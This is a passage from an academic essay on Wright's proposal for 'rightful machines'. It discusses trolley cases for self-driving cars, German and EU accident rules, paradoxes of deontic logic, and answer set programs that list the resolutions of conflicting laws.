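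A legal duty to rescue would not necessarily make Footbridge the same kind of case as Driver. Germany's criminal code, for instance, requires people to help in emergencies only when they can do so without violating other important duties. Wright's general distinction between legal and ethical duties therefore cannot replace the details of rescue law.

### Do real cars face trolley cases?

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that an actual driver or autonomous car will ever have to solve a trolley problem. The best-known accidents fit this view. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the failure was late recognition and braking. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before, and warned the human operator with 0.2 seconds left. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled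 Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that federal investigators also faulted Uber's safety culture.

In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and the robotaxi tried to pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. Both cases raise questions about reasonable care, which is a duty of right, but neither posed a dilemma in which the car had to choose between victims.

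Wright cites Geoff Keeling, a philosopher who defended the relevance of trolley cases in 2020, for the distinction between what makes an action right and how engineers get a machine to do it. A trolley case can help explain what makes an action right even if it never happens on a road, just as a physicist can learn from an experiment that removes friction. It is a poor guide to engineering the machine, because a real car can't detect its surroundings or predict what will happen next with certainty.

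Less dramatic conflicts are common. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes cars that must balance safety, efficiency and compliance with social expectations. Suppose a car can give a cyclist enough room only by crossing a solid line. Traffic law may require the car both to leave that room and to stay on its side of the line, and moving over shifts some risk from the cyclist to oncoming drivers. Wright's procedure may be more useful here than in Driver, because these conflicts recur and a regulator has time to settle them.

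### What public authorities have decided

The German ethics commission that prohibited distinctions by age in 2017 also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It concluded that nobody can fully standardize true dilemmas in advance. The commission was only advisory, so by Wright's standard its rules had no authority to settle disputed rights.

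Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving does have that authority. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm and to put human life above other interests. When a danger to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics. EU rules of 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles contain the same prohibition, and add that a car may not put the lives of its occupants above those of people outside. Casey recounts that in 2016 a Mercedes executive implied that the company's cars would save their occupants first, and that Mercedes then said he had been misquoted.

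Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not rank possible victims. In the United States, courts would probably have to decide such cases under ordinary negligence and product liability law.

Under the German and EU rules, a rightful machine must therefore ignore the age, sex and status of the people in its path, whatever its designers or the public prefer. But the number of people on a track is not a personal characteristic, and none of these laws explicitly requires a car to kill one person to spare five. The German duty to reduce harm is a reason to turn the trolley, while the constitutional court's refusal to let the state sacrifice innocent passengers is a reason against it, so a manufacturer programming for Driver would still need a fallback.

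## A logic for conflicting laws

A machine can follow Wright's procedure for conflicting duties only if it can recognise a conflict. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright borrows an example from the legal philosophers Pablo Navarro and Jorge Rodríguez. One traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, and another forbids them to stop in front of military bases. A local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Nobody intended the contradiction, but any driver who reaches the sign must break one of the two laws.

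Wright wants a logic that can describe this situation and also requires somebody to resolve it. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, cannot even describe it.

### How one contradiction makes everything obligatory

In standard deontic logic, Op means "p is obligatory" and Pp means "p is permitted". One of the axioms is Op → Pp, so whatever is obligatory is permitted. Since p is permitted only if not-p is not obligatory, the axiom amounts to ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), meaning no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The axiom agrees with Kant's claim that duties cannot collide, but it makes the driver's situation impossible by definition.

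Dropping the axiom makes the problem worse. Let p be "the driver stops" and q be any statement, such as "the driver rams the gate".

1. Op, by the first law.
2. O¬p, by the second law.
3. O(p ∧ ¬p), because if two things are each obligatory, doing both is obligatory (aggregation).
4. (p ∧ ¬p) → q, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.
5. O(p ∧ ¬p) → Oq, because if one thing implies another, an obligation to do the first implies an obligation to do the second (inheritance).
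6. Oq, from steps 3 and 5.

One misplaced stop sign would therefore oblige the driver to ram the gate, and by the same argument not to ram it.

Logicians have tried to block each of the middle steps. Paraconsistent deontic logics reject step 4, but most of them then lose some useful inferences. For example, if Smith ought to fight or do alternative service, and ought not to fight, it seems to follow that Smith ought to do alternative service. Most of these logics cannot derive this. Other logics keep step 4 and restrict either aggregation to duties a person can fulfil together or inheritance to permissible acts.

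Wright's main objection is that these logics make the contradiction harmless without removing it. Suppose one statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids them to punish minors, and punishment always means prison. A minor has intentionally killed someone. In a logic with restricted inheritance, it follows that the court must punish her and must not punish her, but not that it must imprison her. Nothing absurd follows, but the court still has no answer. Wright thinks a conflict should "stimulate rational inference rather than shut it down". Under the consistency demand, the court must qualify one of the statutes or rank them.

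This shows that a contradiction-tolerant logic is not enough, but a court could still use one to reason safely while it decides. Wright also wants a logic that sets out the possible decisions and their consequences.

### Skeptical and credulous conclusions

Wright uses non-monotonic logic to handle conflicting laws. Unlike classical logic, it allows a new premise to remove an old conclusion. For example, if birds normally fly and Chilly is a bird, we conclude that Chilly flies. If we then learn that Chilly is a penguin, and that penguins normally don't fly, we withdraw the conclusion.

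Wright starts from a definition in which a conclusion follows from facts and default rules if it follows from the facts together with *every* maximal consistent selection of the rules. For example, if Chilly is a penguin, we can keep the rule "birds fly" or the rule "penguins do not fly", but not both. The first selection implies that Chilly flies and the second implies that Chilly does not, so neither conclusion follows.

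That definition is skeptical, because it accepts only what all the consistent alternatives share. In the case of the minor, a skeptical reasoner concludes only that a minor has killed someone. A credulous reasoner commits to one whole alternative, either the one in which the court must punish her or the one in which it need not. Wright argues that law needs credulous reasoning, because the minor is owed a definite ruling and any enforcement without one would be arbitrary.

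Skeptical reasoning also has difficulty with weak permission, where an act is permitted if we cannot conclude that its opposite is obligatory. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori 2024) shows that three common skeptical methods cannot capture this notion when obligations conflict. In the stop sign example, a skeptical reasoner derives neither obligation, so both stopping and driving on would count as permitted, even though a law forbids each.

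A machine may still need both skeptical reasoning, to identify what the law has already settled, and credulous reasoning, to work out what a public authority could decide about the rest.

Some non-monotonic systems resolve conflicts automatically by preferring the more specific rule. This works well when the rule that penguins don't fly conflicts with the rule that birds fly. In the 2018 thesis, Wright refuses to build this preference into legal reasoning. Suppose killers should be punished, all soldiers are killers, and soldiers should not be punished. The rule about soldiers is more specific, but a particular soldier's killings may have been war crimes. Wright thinks that a court or legislature, not a programmer, should decide which rule prevails.

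### The killer who is a minor

Answer set programming is a practical way to compute the alternatives. A program consists of facts and rules, and a solver finds its answer sets, each of which is a consistent and justified set of conclusions. In its notation, `p :- k` means "p if k", `-p` means that p is false, and `not p` means only that the program cannot prove p.

Wright encodes the case of the minor like this:

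```
k. m. a.             % a killer, who is a minor; an action is taken
p  :- k, not q1.     % rule 1: punish killers, unless qualified
q1 :- a, not p.      % rule 1 is qualified if p is not proved
-p :- m, not q2.     % rule 2: do not punish minors, unless qualified
q2 :- a, not -p.     % rule 2 is qualified if -p is not proved
```

The extra symbols q1 and q2 record which statute has received an exception. If the statutes were encoded in the more obvious way, as "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers", both exceptions would apply to a minor who kills, and neither rule would yield a conclusion about punishment.

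You can check a candidate answer set by hand by deleting every rule that contains `not x` for some x in the candidate, removing the `not` conditions from the remaining rules, and deriving whatever follows. The candidate is an answer set if the derived set equals the candidate.

Take the candidate {k, m, a, q1, -p}. It contains q1, so the first rule goes, and it contains -p, so the last rule goes. The rules that remain are `q1 :- a` and `-p :- m`. Together with the facts they give k, m, a, q1 and -p, which is the candidate. The same check confirms two others:

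| Answer set | Statute qualified | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k, m, a, q1, -p | Punish killers | Do not punish |
| k, m, a, q2, p | Do not punish minors | Punish |
| k, m, a, q1, q2 | Both | None |

There are no others. The first pair of rules makes exactly one of p and q1 true, and the second pair makes exactly one of -p and q2 true. This gives four combinations, but the one containing both p and -p is contradictory, which leaves three.

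The third answer set is consistent but leaves the case undecided. Wright removes it with a constraint:

```
:- not ruling.
ruling :- p.
ruling :- -p.
```

The first line rejects any answer set without a ruling, so two remain. Somebody must then choose between them.

### Amending a rule

Wright's second example is a shooting in self-defence. One rule forbids murder and another permits force by someone who was attacked and tried to retreat. The program returns two answer sets: one forbids the shooting and qualifies the self-defence rule, and the other permits it and qualifies the murder rule. Criminal law has long accepted self-defence as a justification, so Wright writes that exception into the murder rule:

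```
ob(-A) :- murder(A), not qual(r1(A)), not qual(r21(A)).
qual(r21(A)) :- self_defense(A).
```

Here `ob(-A)` means it is obligatory not to do A. The new exception, r21, always applies in self-defence, which leaves only the answer set that permits the shooting. The general exception, r1, stays in place for conflicts nobody has considered yet. In the thesis, Wright then changes the facts so that the shooter did not retreat but was too terrified to understand what was happening. A rule about insanity creates a new conflict, and a further exception resolves it.

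This is roughly how common law develops, with courts adding exceptions as cases arise. Its advantage for a machine is that anyone can read the amended rule and see which decision changed it.

### Two earlier programs, and the doctrine of double effect

Wright criticises two earlier attempts to program moral conflicts. In 2007 Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used answer set programming to model Kant's dispute with Benjamin Constant about whether one may lie to a murderer who asks where a victim is hiding. Ganascia wrote separate programs for Aristotle, Kant and Constant, and preferred Constant's. Wright objects that the programs for Aristotle and Kant judge acts by their consequences, which neither philosopher would accept. The Kantian program, for instance, rejects lying because it leads to a lack of trust.

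Wright's more important objection is that Ganascia mixes law with ethics. Wright reads Kant's essay as being about a legal duty not to lie in official declarations, such as testimony in court. The wish to protect someone is only an ethical reason, so the legal duty prevails under the priority of right, and there is hardly any conflict to program.

For illustration, Wright supposes that the law did recognise a duty to prevent harm, and encodes three rules: witnesses must tell the truth, they may lie to prevent harm, and they must lie to prevent harm. These rules produce three answer sets, one requiring the truth, one requiring the lie and one only permitting the lie. If a court rules that the exceptions for preventing harm never cover perjury, only the answer set requiring the truth remains.

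The second program, by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya (2011), applies the doctrine of double effect to the Bystander case. The doctrine can permit an act that causes harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good aim, but it forbids causing the harm as a means to that aim. The program rejects every option labelled as an intentional killing, then chooses the remaining option with the fewest deaths, so the bystander throws the switch.

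Wright points out that the program's verdicts depend mostly on labels that Pereira and Saptawijaya entered themselves. They labelled the death on the side track unintentional, and the program did not reason about whether this was right. They also defended the doctrine on the grounds that it fits majority opinion, but reported only whether most people approved in each case. In one case, the track loops back, so the trolley must hit one person to avoid killing the five. They listed turning the trolley as impermissible, although 48% of respondents had judged it permissible.

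Wright thinks even a better program for double effect would not suit a rightful machine, because the doctrine depends on a person's reasons for acting and duties of right do not. One driver might turn the trolley to save the five, another out of fear of punishment, and a third for fun. Their acts differ ethically, but Wright says their legal position is the same.

This argument needs qualifying, because Wright's definition of murder requires an intentional act. Legal liability for a killing often depends on whether the killer knew what the act would do, whatever its purpose. But purpose sometimes matters too. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), for example, the US Supreme Court relied on a doctor's purpose to distinguish pain relief that may hasten death from assisted suicide. So although a rightful machine should not apply double effect as an ethical principle of its own, it would have to respect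 a similar distinction where the law makes one.

### What Wright's trolley program returns

The thesis ends with programs for Footbridge and Driver. Both contain a rule against murder and a rule that permits killing out of necessity. For Footbridge the solver returns one answer set, which forbids pushing the man. For Driver it returns three:

| Answer set | Staying on course | Turning |
| --- | --- | --- |
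| 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 3 | Forbidden | No ruling |

Wright concludes that Driver is a dilemma that public law has not resolved. Most US states would probably reject necessity as a defence to murder, but Wisconsin reduces the charge to manslaughter. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute, favours allowing the defence.

The first answer set describes a dilemma, but all three forbid staying on course, so the program has already settled half of the question that Wright says is open. This is because only an act can qualify the murder rule, and the program treats an omission as an act only where there is a prior duty. Wright argues that the driver has such a duty, but it is not among the listed facts. Adding it would produce five answer sets, two of which contain no ruling on staying on course. None of the five would permit staying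 on course, because Wright supplies the elements of necessity only for turning.

The difference between the two cases also comes from facts entered by hand. Wright enters staying on course as a killing in Driver, but does not enter letting the five die as a killing in Footbridge. The legal analysis therefore separates the cases before the program runs, and Wright makes a similar complaint about Pereira and Saptawijaya. In Wright's defence, these inputs are claims about law that a court could correct. The program also doesn't count lives, since it treats "five" as the name of a person. It would need an addition to apply Wright's fallback of minimizing harm.

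### Belief revision or answer sets

Wright has not always preferred answer sets. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* says that non-monotonic logic can meet the consistency demand "with certain reservations", and that a logic of belief revision may be better. The best-known belief revision logic is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It defines how to add a statement to a system, remove one, and revise the system to accept a new statement without contradiction.

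In the minor's case, a revision would replace "punish killers" with "punish killers who are not minors". A non-monotonic logic can leave both original rules in place and rely on a separate ranking. Alchourrón objected that this blurs the difference between describing the law and changing it. In the 2022 paper, Wright agrees that AGM may better reflect Kant's ideal of a consistent public system, because it makes every refinement of a rule as explicit as possible. Wright also notes there that non-monotonic logics have efficient implementations, including answer set programming.

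The 2023 paper adopts answer sets and does not discuss AGM, perhaps because writing explicit exceptions into the rules achieves much of what Wright valued in AGM. Each answer set shows which rule needs an exception, and the programmer then writes the chosen exception into that rule. The thesis had already used answer sets while recommending further work on AGM, so this was not a simple change of mind.

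### How far the proposal gets

The program lists the consistent options but deliberately does not choose among them, because Wright holds that the choice belongs to a public authority. But clingo, the solver Wright uses, stops by default at the first answer set it finds. A car that acted on that result would be choosing between two duties based on which answer set the solver happened to find first, which is the kind of arbitrariness that the demand for consistency excludes. Wright suggests that a complete system would include a way to select an answer set and fallback rules for unresolved conflicts, but does not build either.

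Another difficulty is that each new qualification doubles the number of candidate combinations, so ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Solvers discard inconsistent candidates efficiently, but a court would have to review the rest. Wright's ruling constraint also removes too few answer sets, because a ruling on any one disputed act satisfies it. Two unrelated conflicts like the minor's would leave eight answer sets, only four of which include a ruling on both. The third answer set for Driver survives for the same reason. Requiring a ruling on each disputed act would fix the constraint.

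Somebody must also supply the facts and the legal concepts. Wright concedes that the facts in the shooting example are "somewhat stipulative" and that a real machine would need perception to generate them. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg failed at perception. A language model could help translate statutes into rules, but someone would still have to check the translation against the law. All of Wright's programs are small demonstrations, and none has controlled a machine.

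Wright replies in the 2022 paper that reasoning about duties of right may require a logic, but that engineers could make a machine conform to those duties by symbolic programming, machine learning or a mixture. This is a good answer to the objection that modern cars do not run on logic programs, but it does not explain how anyone would establish that a learned system conforms.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) take the engineering further in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. They give each obligation a priority, and the solver looks for the answer set with the least serious violations. If a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but a child needs to go to hospital, the program's solution is to go to the hospital. The researchers also used a logic program to filter the moves of a learning agent that played Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts. The agent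 ate about 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 under an earlier logic-based supervisor. Some violations were unavoidable, as when two ghosts cornered it.

This is a working example of the mixture Wright mentions, though in a very simple world. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that even simple obligations can require many constraints. Their method also needs someone to rank the obligations in advance. Wright could accept such a ranking if it came from a legislature or court, but not if the programmer invented it.

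In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) treat obligations as constraints that particular conditions can switch off. They apply this to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either join the French resistance or stay with his mother. Their program returns one answer set for each choice and, like Wright's, does not select between them. They and Hatschka and colleagues also handle duties that arise when someone violates another duty. Wright's examples leave these out, but a self-driving car would need them, since a driver who has caused a collision must still stop and help. Engineers might not have to build all of this from scratch, because Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* presents a system that adds obligations, prohibitions and permissions directly to answer set programming, including obligations that allow exceptions.
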